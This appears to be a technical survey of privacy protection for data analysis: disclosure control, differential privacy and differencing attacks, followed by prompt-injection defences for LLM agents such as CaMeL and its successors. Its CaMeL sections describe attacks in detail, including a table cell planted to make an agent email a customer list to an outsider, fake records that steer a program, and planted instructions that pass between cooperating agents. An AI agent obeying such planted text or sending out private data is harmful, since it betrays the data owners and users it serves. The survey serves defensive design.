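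OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* gives a medical example. One table shows that 8 of 20 people aged 21 to 30 have heart disease. Another shows that 7 of the 19 men in that group have it, so the one woman must have it too.

OpenSAFELY's rules would disguise this. Researchers must hide any count of 7 or fewer and round the others to the nearest 5, so the first table would show 10 of 20. The second would show 20 men and no figure for heart disease. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* (2023) raised the threshold to 7 and made rounding compulsory. Under the old threshold of 5, rounding did little to hide the smallest published counts, because a "5" could only mean 6 or 7.

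Rounding doesn't always work, though. Suppose two groups are identical except that the second has one extra person, and the number with heart disease rises from 12 to 13. The published figure rises from 10 to 15, so anyone who knows who the extra person is learns that they have heart disease. If the extra person has the disease, the published figure reveals it about one time in five.

Thresholds also vary a lot between institutions. DataSHIELD's default allows groups of 3, while UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* rejects every count below 10, even zero. Higher thresholds hide more about rare conditions, and no threshold stops someone from subtracting one large group from another.

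### Checking each question against earlier ones

A system could instead use query auditing, which means recording earlier questions and refusing any new one that would complete a differencing attack. Comparing each new group with each earlier one isn't enough. In the salary example, the analyst could ask for the average of all 40 employees, then of 20 of them, then of 19 others. Each group differs from the other two by at least 20 people, but the three averages together give the salary of the one employee in neither smaller group.

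The auditor therefore has to consider every combination of earlier answers. For totals and averages, software can do this with linear algebra. When questions also involve medians or maximums, the calculation can become too slow to be practical.

A refusal can itself disclose information. Suppose three people have different salaries and the analyst knows that the highest is 90,000. The analyst then asks for the highest salary among the first two people. If it is 90,000, the auditor can answer without revealing the third person's exact salary. If it is lower, the answer would reveal that the third person earns 90,000, so the auditor refuses. The analyst can work out the reason for the refusal and learn the same fact. To prevent this, the auditor has to decide whether to refuse without looking at the true answer, which means refusing many harmless questions as well.

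Auditing also fails if two users share their answers, or if someone combines a new answer with a table published years earlier. In its guidance, OpenSAFELY warns about a related case, in which a researcher adds one diagnosis code to a study, reruns it, and exposes the few patients who have that code. The researcher may have to wait until enough patients have changed doctors.

DataSHIELD records every command, mainly so that a data owner can investigate later. Avraam and colleagues note that a single-step disclosure would look like an ordinary analysis in the log, so the function itself has to prevent it. Attacks that need several steps leave a pattern that software could look for, and DataSHIELD's developers are working on a monitor that would block such attacks in real time.

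### A weakness in DataSHIELD and its repair

*Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks* (Huth, Arruda and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that combined approved functions to recover the body mass index of all 250 people in an artificial test dataset. The largest error was two trillionths.

The weakness was that DataSHIELD let analysts mix their own data with private data. An analyst could place columns of known numbers on the server and ask for statistics that combined them with a private column. Each answer gave one equation about the private values, and with enough answers the analyst could solve for all of them. Every request covered all 250 people, so the minimum group size had no effect. Adding random noise to the answers didn't prevent this either while requests were unlimited, because the analyst could repeat the attack and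 average out the noise.

Huth and colleagues worked with DataSHIELD's developers to find the functions that made this possible. DataSHIELD now blocks eight of them by default, mostly functions that generate random numbers or sequences or that send the analyst's own data to the server. Ordinary analyses rarely need these functions, so blocking them has little effect on most analysts' work.

Differencing is harder to fix. DataSHIELD has a stricter setting that blocks functions for selecting subsets, joining tables and recoding variables, but it is off by default. Turning it on would make the system almost useless to an epidemiologist, who couldn't, for example, select women over 50.

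Against such attacks, DataSHIELD relies on contracts, logs and the threat of losing access. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* states that a malicious analyst may be able to reconstruct some records, but reports no known case of this. These measures give researchers a strong reason to behave, because their careers are at risk. They don't deter a language model from following an instruction hidden in a table, and the log would point to the innocent user who started the model.

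### Differential privacy

The DataSHIELD attack is an instance of a general result. Dinur and Nissim's *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003) considers a database that holds one secret bit, such as a diagnosis, for each of *n* people. It proves that if the error in every answer is much smaller than the square root of *n*, someone who asks enough questions can reconstruct almost the whole database. For 10,000 people, that means errors well below 100. A system that answers many questions accurately therefore can't keep everyone's data private, whatever rules it applies to each question.

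Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith responded in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006) with a way to measure and limit the loss of privacy, now known as differential privacy. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*)

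Changing one person's record can make a result at most e^ε times as likely. This factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1, and 20 for ε = 3. Unlike the protection from any minimum group size, this guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows.

The simplest way to achieve this for a number is the Laplace mechanism. First work out the sensitivity Δ, the most that one person's record can change the answer. For a count, Δ is 1. Then add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale

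*b* = Δ / ε

Noise of size *x* has a probability density proportional to e^(−|*x*|/*b*). If one record shifts the true answer by at most Δ, it changes the likelihood of any published figure by a factor of at most e^(Δ/*b*), which equals e^ε.

Each further answer adds to the loss, and the values of ε add up, so the data owner sets a total, the privacy budget, and divides it among the answers. If a total budget of 1 is split evenly over 16 counts, each count gets ε = 1/16 and needs noise of scale 16, which gives an average error of 16. About one count in twenty is off by more than 48. Errors of this size hardly matter in a count of 40,000 patients but make a count of 40 useless.

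Setting the noise for an average requires a known range of values. If salaries lie between 0 and 200,000, one person can change the average of 40 salaries by up to 5,000. If this average were one of 16 answers, it would need noise of scale 80,000, which is more than the average itself. With 40,000 employees, the scale falls to 80.

Asking related questions together can use much less of the privacy budget. If the 16 counts are the numbers of patients in 16 separate regions, changing one person's record alters at most two of them, by one each, so noise of scale 2 is enough for the whole table.

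Huth and colleagues found that a privacy budget stopped their attack at every level they tried, up to a total ε of about 1.1. But a single covariance, a standard measure of how two variables move together, used up the entire budget, so even a basic analysis of two variables was impossible. The problem would be smaller with larger datasets, where each person affects the result less, but researchers studying a few hundred patients would lose most of their methods. ISGlobal's *Disclosure filter configurations* describes a DataSHIELD package with optional differential privacy whose default ε is 3, a much weaker guarantee.

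### What a chain of tool calls releases

When a model makes single tool calls, every figure a tool returns is released to at least the model and its host. The strongest model in InData made about 16 calls per Hard question. If each call returned a different count and the total privacy budget were 1, each count would need noise of scale 16.

But not every call returns new information about the data. In the 13-call solution to the question about water use, one call reads the column names, three return only file names, three do arithmetic on earlier results and one reports the answer. The other five compute figures from the data: a mean, a standard deviation, a median and two percentiles. Arithmetic on figures that are already noisy uses no more of the budget, so if the rows were patients, each of these five figures could have a fifth of it.

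A program that ran the same steps without showing the intermediate results would release only the final ratio. Hidden intermediate results use none of the privacy budget, so all of it could be used for the ratio. This is a privacy argument for generated code, or for programs that call tools, over single tool calls.

For complicated analyses, the saving is smaller than it appears. The noise added to the final figure has to mask any effect one person's record can have on it, and here one record can shift the cut-off, the median and both percentiles. It is difficult to bound that combined effect for an arbitrary program, but a designer can do it once for a predefined function. A few larger tools that each complete a common analysis may therefore suit differential privacy better than many small ones.

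*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) tested ways to allocate a privacy budget when some values depend on others. With an average total budget of 1.25 and one type of noise, 10.2% of risk classifications were wrong under the method labelled "All" and 4.6% under "Roots". The labels suggest that "All" adds noise to every value and "Roots" only to the values from which the others follow. If so, the result supports calculating as much as possible from a few noisy figures.

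A budget also has to cover more than one question. A user who asks ten questions like the one about water use receives 50 figures, and once the budget is gone the system must stop answering from that dataset. According to *Agents That Know Too Much*, accounting for a whole session of agent queries is an open problem. One alternative in the survey is to use the budget once to create a synthetic dataset that an agent can query freely. The agent could also debug its code there, but it would miss any pattern the synthetic data didn't preserve.

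Hosting the model locally keeps intermediate figures from an outside company but not necessarily from the user. If the model reads exact figures and then writes a free-text answer, no noise formula accounts for what the answer might include.

### Error messages and refusals

Error messages are harder to protect than numbers because Laplace noise cannot be added to text. A message reporting that a column contains the unexpected value "HIV positive" discloses a diagnosis. Even a plain refusal because a group is too small reveals that the group has fewer than three members.

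DataSHIELD's functions return only status messages that its developers consider safe. OpenSAFELY treats log files as possible disclosures, and under its guidance, researchers should very rarely need to release them. A similar rule for a model would replace each error with one of a few fixed codes, which would make the model's mistakes harder to repair. InData's limit of 500 characters per message allows more information about the cause to reach the model, but also more of the data.

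OpenSAFELY's dummy data offer a better compromise. As with Dahl's empty database, a model could read every error in full, because none would concern a real person. Testing on dummy data would miss only the faults that depend on the real records. The model would also not read text an attacker had planted in those records unless the released results contained it.

Human output checking would suit such a system only if the system released few results. Two people who can review one table at the end of a study can't review 16 intermediate figures for every question while the model waits.

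### Language models and protected data

*Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) reports that secure research environments are now the default route to sensitive data such as health records. Even agreements that let researchers keep data on their own machines often forbid sending individual records to outside models. The paper lists four options: a local model, an outside model that sees only a description of the data, an outside model that sees a synthetic version of the data, or a model in an approved secure environment.

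Pawlak and colleagues explicitly base their software on DataSHIELD and OpenSAFELY, with the model taking the researcher's place. A description of the table replaces the dummy data, a local sandbox replaces the secure environment, and software that controls what returns to the model replaces the output checkers. The last substitution is the weakest because that software can't yet remove sensitive values from logs.

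One of their applications, which explains charts on a dashboard for European cities, follows DataSHIELD's approach more closely. A fixed function calculates a short profile of each indicator, with figures such as its latest value, trend and extremes, and the model receives this profile instead of the full series. Each indicator has a disclosure level that determines which figures the profile includes. At the most open level, the profile still contains individual observations, namely the latest value and the extremes.

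The application also compares every number in the model's answer with the numbers the model received. If one doesn't match, the application requests a new answer, then deletes any sentence that still contains an unmatched number. In one example about household waste, all 11 numbers matched. This check catches invented figures, but it doesn't detect when the model attaches a correct figure to the wrong quantity.

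*LAFA* (2025) goes further towards automating the analyst. Its agents turn a plain-language question into a series of operations on data held at several sites, with privacy protection that earlier agent systems lacked. Because the model plans the analysis and fixed operations process the data, this is essentially tool-only analysis in a DataSHIELD-like setting.

The institute behind OpenSAFELY has so far published more cautious work. Bennett Institute (2026) describes CodeBot, a prototype that checks whether the methods described in a paper match its code. Its developers tested it on OpenSAFELY's published papers and public code, so it needed no patient records. OpenSAFELY's restriction on language models applies to those that process the records themselves. A model that only writes analysis code from dummy data would need no more access than a human researcher has at that stage, and its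 code would go through the same public log and two checkers.

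## CaMeL: restricting the language and tracking the data

OpenSAFELY's researchers write their code on dummy data, so text hidden in a patient's record cannot influence it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies a similar separation to language models. It also runs only a restricted form of Python and tracks where every value came from.

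### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL uses two models, a planner and a reader, which *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the privileged and the quarantined model. The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program that calls them. It never sees the data the tools return. The reader handles text that an outsider may have written, for example to find an address in an email. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the text can only make it return a wrong value.

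*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that the CaMeL researchers found in the two-model design Simon Willison proposed in 2023. If the reader model looks up the address for a confidential document, a hidden instruction can make it return the attacker's address. The program then runs as planned but sends the document to the attacker.

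CaMeL's custom interpreter is meant to prevent this. It executes the planner's program and attaches two labels to each value. *Sources* records where the value came from, and *Readers* records who may see it. A value calculated from others inherits their sources and restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call based on the arguments and their labels. The policy for changing a password, for instance, requires the new password to come from the user.

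### A table that asks for the customer list

Suppose an analyst wants to send the average order value and the customer list to the account manager, whose address is in the notes column of the orders table. With some invented function names, the planner's program might look like this:

```python
orders = read_table("orders")
average = mean(orders, "value")
manager = ask_reader("Find the account manager's email address", orders)
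customers = read_table("customers")
send_email(recipient=manager, body=f"Average order: {average}",
           attachment=customers)
```

Customers can also write in the notes column, and one has entered an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. A model that read this cell while making ordinary tool calls might send a second email. CaMeL's planner never reads the cell, so its program sends only one email regardless of what the cell contains. But the reader does read the cell and may return the outside address as the manager's.

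When the program reaches its last line, the values have these labels:

| Value | Sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `orders` | Orders table, partly written by customers | Sales team |
| `average` | Orders table | Sales team |
| `manager` | Orders table, through the reader | Sales team |
| `customers` | Customer database | Sales team |

The policy for sending email could be:

```python
if can_read(recipient, [body, attachment]):
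    return Allowed()
return Denied("The recipient may not read this data.")
```

The interpreter stops the call because the outsider is not on the sales team. An email to the real manager, who is on the team, would be sent. A stricter policy could require the address to come from the user's request. That would also stop the attack, but it would reject the real manager's address too, because both addresses came from the same table. The analyst would then have to type the address or approve the message.

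The labels matter even when the recipient is fixed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) illustrates this with a formal example of a two-model agent without labels. The reader model copies private notes into a reply, and the program sends it. With labels, the reply inherits the restrictions on the notes, so a check can catch it.

Suppose the customer places a fake order instead of writing an instruction. If nine real orders average 400, a fake one for 10,400 raises the average to 1,400. The labels correctly show that the average came from the orders table and that the sales team may read it, so the interpreter allows the email. CaMeL tracks where a figure came from but doesn't check whether it is true. A policy could block every figure based on data that outsiders can edit, but then the analyst could never get the average. CaMeL therefore offers little protection against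 the kind of false evidence that misled BigQuery's agent.

A false figure can also change what the program does. If the program offers a discount whenever the average falls below 300, a few tiny fake orders could trigger the discount. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The data can select any step that the planner wrote, but cannot add a new one.

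Labels also complicate publishing statistics. An average over 40,000 patients inherits the restrictions on all 40,000 records, so under a strict policy only people allowed to read all the records can see it. To publish it, someone has to write a rule that lifts the restrictions, perhaps for groups above a certain size. That rule would be exposed to the same subtraction attacks as DataSHIELD.

### Results on AgentDojo

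Researchers mostly test CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Alhindi used. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, the chat service Slack and a travel service. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on it without a defence. GPT-5.5 completed 89% of the tasks and GPT-4.1 75%, and the average across the five models was 71%.

Two papers tested CaMeL with its policies on and off. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) used the 16 banking tasks, three times each, and *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) used the 21 Slack tasks. The planner and the reader were still separate when the policies were off. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

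| Tasks | Model | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 67 | 38 |
| Banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 71 | 38 |
| Slack | GPT-5.4 | 81 | 24 |
| Slack | Claude Opus 4.8 | 76 | 29 |
| Slack | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 24 |
| Slack | Claude Sonnet 5 | 62 | 19 |

The samples are small, but the policies clearly stop a lot of legitimate work. Two other runs, also with policies, covered all 97 tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues' results imply that CaMeL completed 49 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. An adapted version in *SecureClaw* (2026) completed only 29, and none of the 629 attacks on it succeeded. SecureClaw itself, a competing defence, completed 59 tasks and let a few attacks through.

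The security that the policies add is harder to measure. Garby and colleagues point out that in 97 of their 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs an action that the planner's program would never contain. Separating the two models should stop these attacks without any labels. In the other 47 combinations, the program already contains the action the attacker wants, so the labels should matter. But with the policies off, only three of 282 such attacks succeeded. On these attacks, the policies prevented very little and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

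The policies would probably show a larger benefit against stronger attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without any defence, and they warn that an attacker who adapts to the model could do better. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case in their own system, ELBA, by forcing any model that read a planted instruction to treat that instruction as its task. Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them.

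The separation of planner and reader can also fail when the planner writes a program that is too general. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In Garby and colleagues' tests with the policies off, the planner sometimes wrote a program that could carry out any tool call the file named. Whoever controlled the file could then choose the agent's actions, as though the planner had read the file.

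CaMeL also costs more to run. In a test with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on AgentDojo's median task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). A better planner might need fewer attempts, but the reader would still add model calls.

### What AgentDojo cannot show about statistics

AgentDojo's tasks mostly involve messages, payments, files and bookings. They do not test whether a planner can write a correct regression for a table it has never seen, or how fast the interpreter would process a million rows. The attackers' goals are actions, such as sending money, so the benchmark does not cover attacks that plant a figure to distort an average.

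The policies might interfere less with data analysis than with AgentDojo tasks. Many AgentDojo tasks require the agent to act on information from an untrusted source, for example by paying a bill described in a file. An analysis often ends with a number being shown to the person who asked for it, which a simple policy can allow.

Planning without seeing the data might be a bigger drawback. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output before deciding how to process it, but CaMeL's planner has to know the format beforehand. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add full descriptions of each tool's output to get reasonable results. For a table, the planner would need the column names, units, date formats and codes for missing values. These descriptions would have to come from someone trustworthy, since a column name can contain a planted instruction.

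AssetOpsBench tests agents on questions about industrial equipment, such as which of a cooling unit's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. On 112 of its tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the completion rate of CaMeL without policies was 21.6 percentage points lower than that of undefended agents, averaged over five models. For the two strongest models, the gap was 13.4 points. Most failures happened because the planner had fixed the steps before seeing the data. Sometimes an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data from a nearby period instead, and the program continued with the wrong data.

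Some analyses do not fit the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that two-model systems cannot handle tasks whose required steps appear only in untrusted data. For example, a workbook might include a page of notes on how to correct its own figures.

The design could help organisations that cannot send their data to an outside model. The planner receives only the request, so it can be a strong hosted model, while a smaller reader runs on the organisation's own machine. Willison calls this a privacy bonus. The organisation would still disclose the question and the description of the table.

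### Monty: a restricted language without labels

A restricted interpreter can be useful without tracking data. Monty, the fast interpreter from Pydantic's comparison of start-up times, lets programs call only the functions an application provides. In the main example in Pydantic's *Monty*, a model writes a program to work out how long a chocolate bar could power a light bulb. The program calls a `nutrition` function, does the arithmetic and prints the answer.

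Monty is the kind of runtime that programmatic tool calling needs. It leaves dangerous operations out of the language, whereas PandasAI's filter searched for dangerous code in programs written in a powerful language. Unless the application grants more access, a Monty program cannot use files or the network and, according to Pydantic's *Security Model*, "cannot express an operation that touches the host". Pydantic's *The Python Subset* lists functions, simple classes and other common features as supported. In *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had Claude Code examine the software and reports that unsupported features generally produce clean errors, which a model can use to rewrite its program.

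Monty can also pause a program at a function call and save its state, so a person could approve a change hours later without a machine running in the meantime. This helps restore the approval steps that are lost when a program makes many calls at once.

The protection depends on the interpreter having no serious flaws, because by default Monty has no container or virtual machine beneath it. In a public contest to break it, someone found a vulnerability, which Pydantic has since fixed. The company later added the option to run Monty in a separate process or on another machine. Pydantic explains that if Monty runs on another machine, an attacker who escapes reaches that machine and not the one running the application.

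Monty does not track data. If an application offers one function that reads the customer list and another that sends email, a program can pass the list from one to the other. In the earlier example, Monty would protect the analyst's computer but allow the program to email the list. The developer would have to prevent this inside the email function, which receives the list with no record of its source.

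### Why pandas and NumPy do not fit

Monty cannot run pandas or NumPy because their compiled parts rely on the internal structures of CPython, the standard Python interpreter. A new interpreter would have to reproduce those structures closely. Pydantic writes that Monty will probably never support third-party libraries.

Security is another obstacle, because adding the whole of pandas would restore much of the file and network access that the language leaves out.

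Labels are even harder to track for an interpreter like CaMeL's. It can follow operations in the planner's program, but a call to pandas sends a table into compiled code and gets back only a result, so the interpreter cannot determine which cells contributed to it. The interpreter could give the result every label on the table. That is safe, but a single notes column written by customers would then make every figure from the table untrusted.

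Labelling each column separately would be more useful, but every operation would then need its own rule. For example, the average order value depends only on the `value` column. If the program first keeps only the orders whose notes mention a refund, the average also depends on the notes, even though none of their text appears in the result. A rule that did not account for the filter would omit the notes' label. Pandas has hundreds of functions, some of which accept other functions as arguments, so writing correct rules for them all would be a huge job.

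One solution is to run pandas outside the restricted language, inside predefined functions, with the usual loss of flexibility. A planner could combine functions like InData's 100 tools, and the interpreter would need a labelling rule for only those 100. Flyte, a system for running data workflows, divides the work similarly. *Sandboxing*, from its documentation, describes programs that run in Monty and call known tools, which run in full containers with any packages they need. When the model writes pandas code itself, Flyte offers a separate container, which takes seconds to start and has no labels.

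*Flowsh* (2026) instead gives an agent's entire command shell one label, which accumulates the labels of everything the commands read. It checks the policy only when a command affects a file or the network. An ordinary pandas script should be able to run this way without changes. But after reading one private file, the script can produce only private output. This hardly matters if it reads one table and returns one figure to the table's owner, but it seriously limits a long session that mixes public and private data.

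### Weaknesses in the tracking

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can fail to track private information. Suppose a variable starts as "yes" and the program changes it to "no" only if a customer's balance is below 10,000. Otherwise, the change never runs, so the interpreter never labels the variable private. Its value is still "yes", which reveals that the balance is at least 10,000.

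An attacker who can only edit a table cannot easily exploit this, because the planner writes the program without seeing the table, but a dishonest user could do so by asking for such a program. CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy. Tallam and Miller (2025) criticise this assumption in *Operationalizing CaMeL* because people can be tricked into pasting in a hostile prompt. The assumption also excludes attacks by the internal user in *Data Agents Under Attack* who tries to see more than their account permits.

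The loop that retries failed programs can also leak private data. If a policy blocks a call only when a private value is above some limit, a failure reveals that the value is above it. CaMeL's loop runs outside the data tracking, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole value. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one number among a million.

Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked a team of three CaMeL agents to send a summary to a colleague. One agent read the database, and another put the summary into its written instructions to a third. The third agent's planner treated those instructions, including the planted part, as a user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

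The researchers had switched the policies off, but policies might not have helped, because the labels did not pass between agents. Their fix sends data separately from instructions, keeps the data's labels, and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL, and 0% with the fix.

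### Newer designs

ELBA, a system by Zhou and colleagues, lets a model read some data and then write the next part of the program, without having to plan everything in advance. The model's permissions fall to match the least trusted source it has read. The programs are in Haskell, whose type system can reject a forbidden action before it runs. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but took roughly three times as long.

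ELBA can also stop a model from making things up. In one test, agents compiled lists of academic references, and ELBA allowed only entries fetched from a publication database. None of the resulting 925 references had a wrong author, year or identifier, while 19 of the 1,002 from an ordinary agent did. The same technique could ensure that every figure in a report comes from an approved calculation, though the model could still choose the wrong calculation.

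Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, lets the planner declare in advance that the program may act on a particular piece of untrusted data. It also tests its program on simulated data and can correct it before touching anything real. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's rate with policies on. The comparison somewhat favours Randori, which enforces only some of CaMeL's policies.

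Only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. As with the fake order, the false content had the same labels that genuine content in the same place would have had.

CaMeLoT, from Nikolaou and colleagues, keeps CaMeL's design but checks the program before running it, which avoids running an analysis that a policy would block at the last step. It can also enforce an order of events, such as requiring approval before the program disconnects a computer from the network. It could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies before the program runs. Most of the others depend on facts known only at run time, such as who has access to a shared file.

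### Who writes the policies

The CaMeL researchers acknowledge, in a passage Willison quotes, that the system suffers from "users needing to codify and specify security policies and maintain them". They also warn that people who must approve too many actions may stop reading the requests. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

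The work of writing policies grows with the number of tools. AgentDojo's small simulated services needed 28 policies, and many companies have hundreds of internal interfaces. Tallam and Miller expect duplicated and inconsistent rules. They propose shared rules that non-programmers can read, with the strictest checks reserved for actions that are hard to undo. In *Flowsh*, people only have to configure labels and rules about those labels, which should leave less room for error.

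In data analysis, the data's owner is probably best placed to decide who may read each column, just as data owners set their own limits in DataSHIELD. Each tool's developer can then write the rule for calling that tool. Neither can foresee every question an analyst will ask, so some legitimate requests will need an exception.

*SPA* (2026) objects that guarantees of this kind depend on every tool's policy being correct and complete. A missing rule is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because nobody notices the omission. If nobody marks a salary column as private, for example, the interpreter will let a program email it to anyone and will record no violation.
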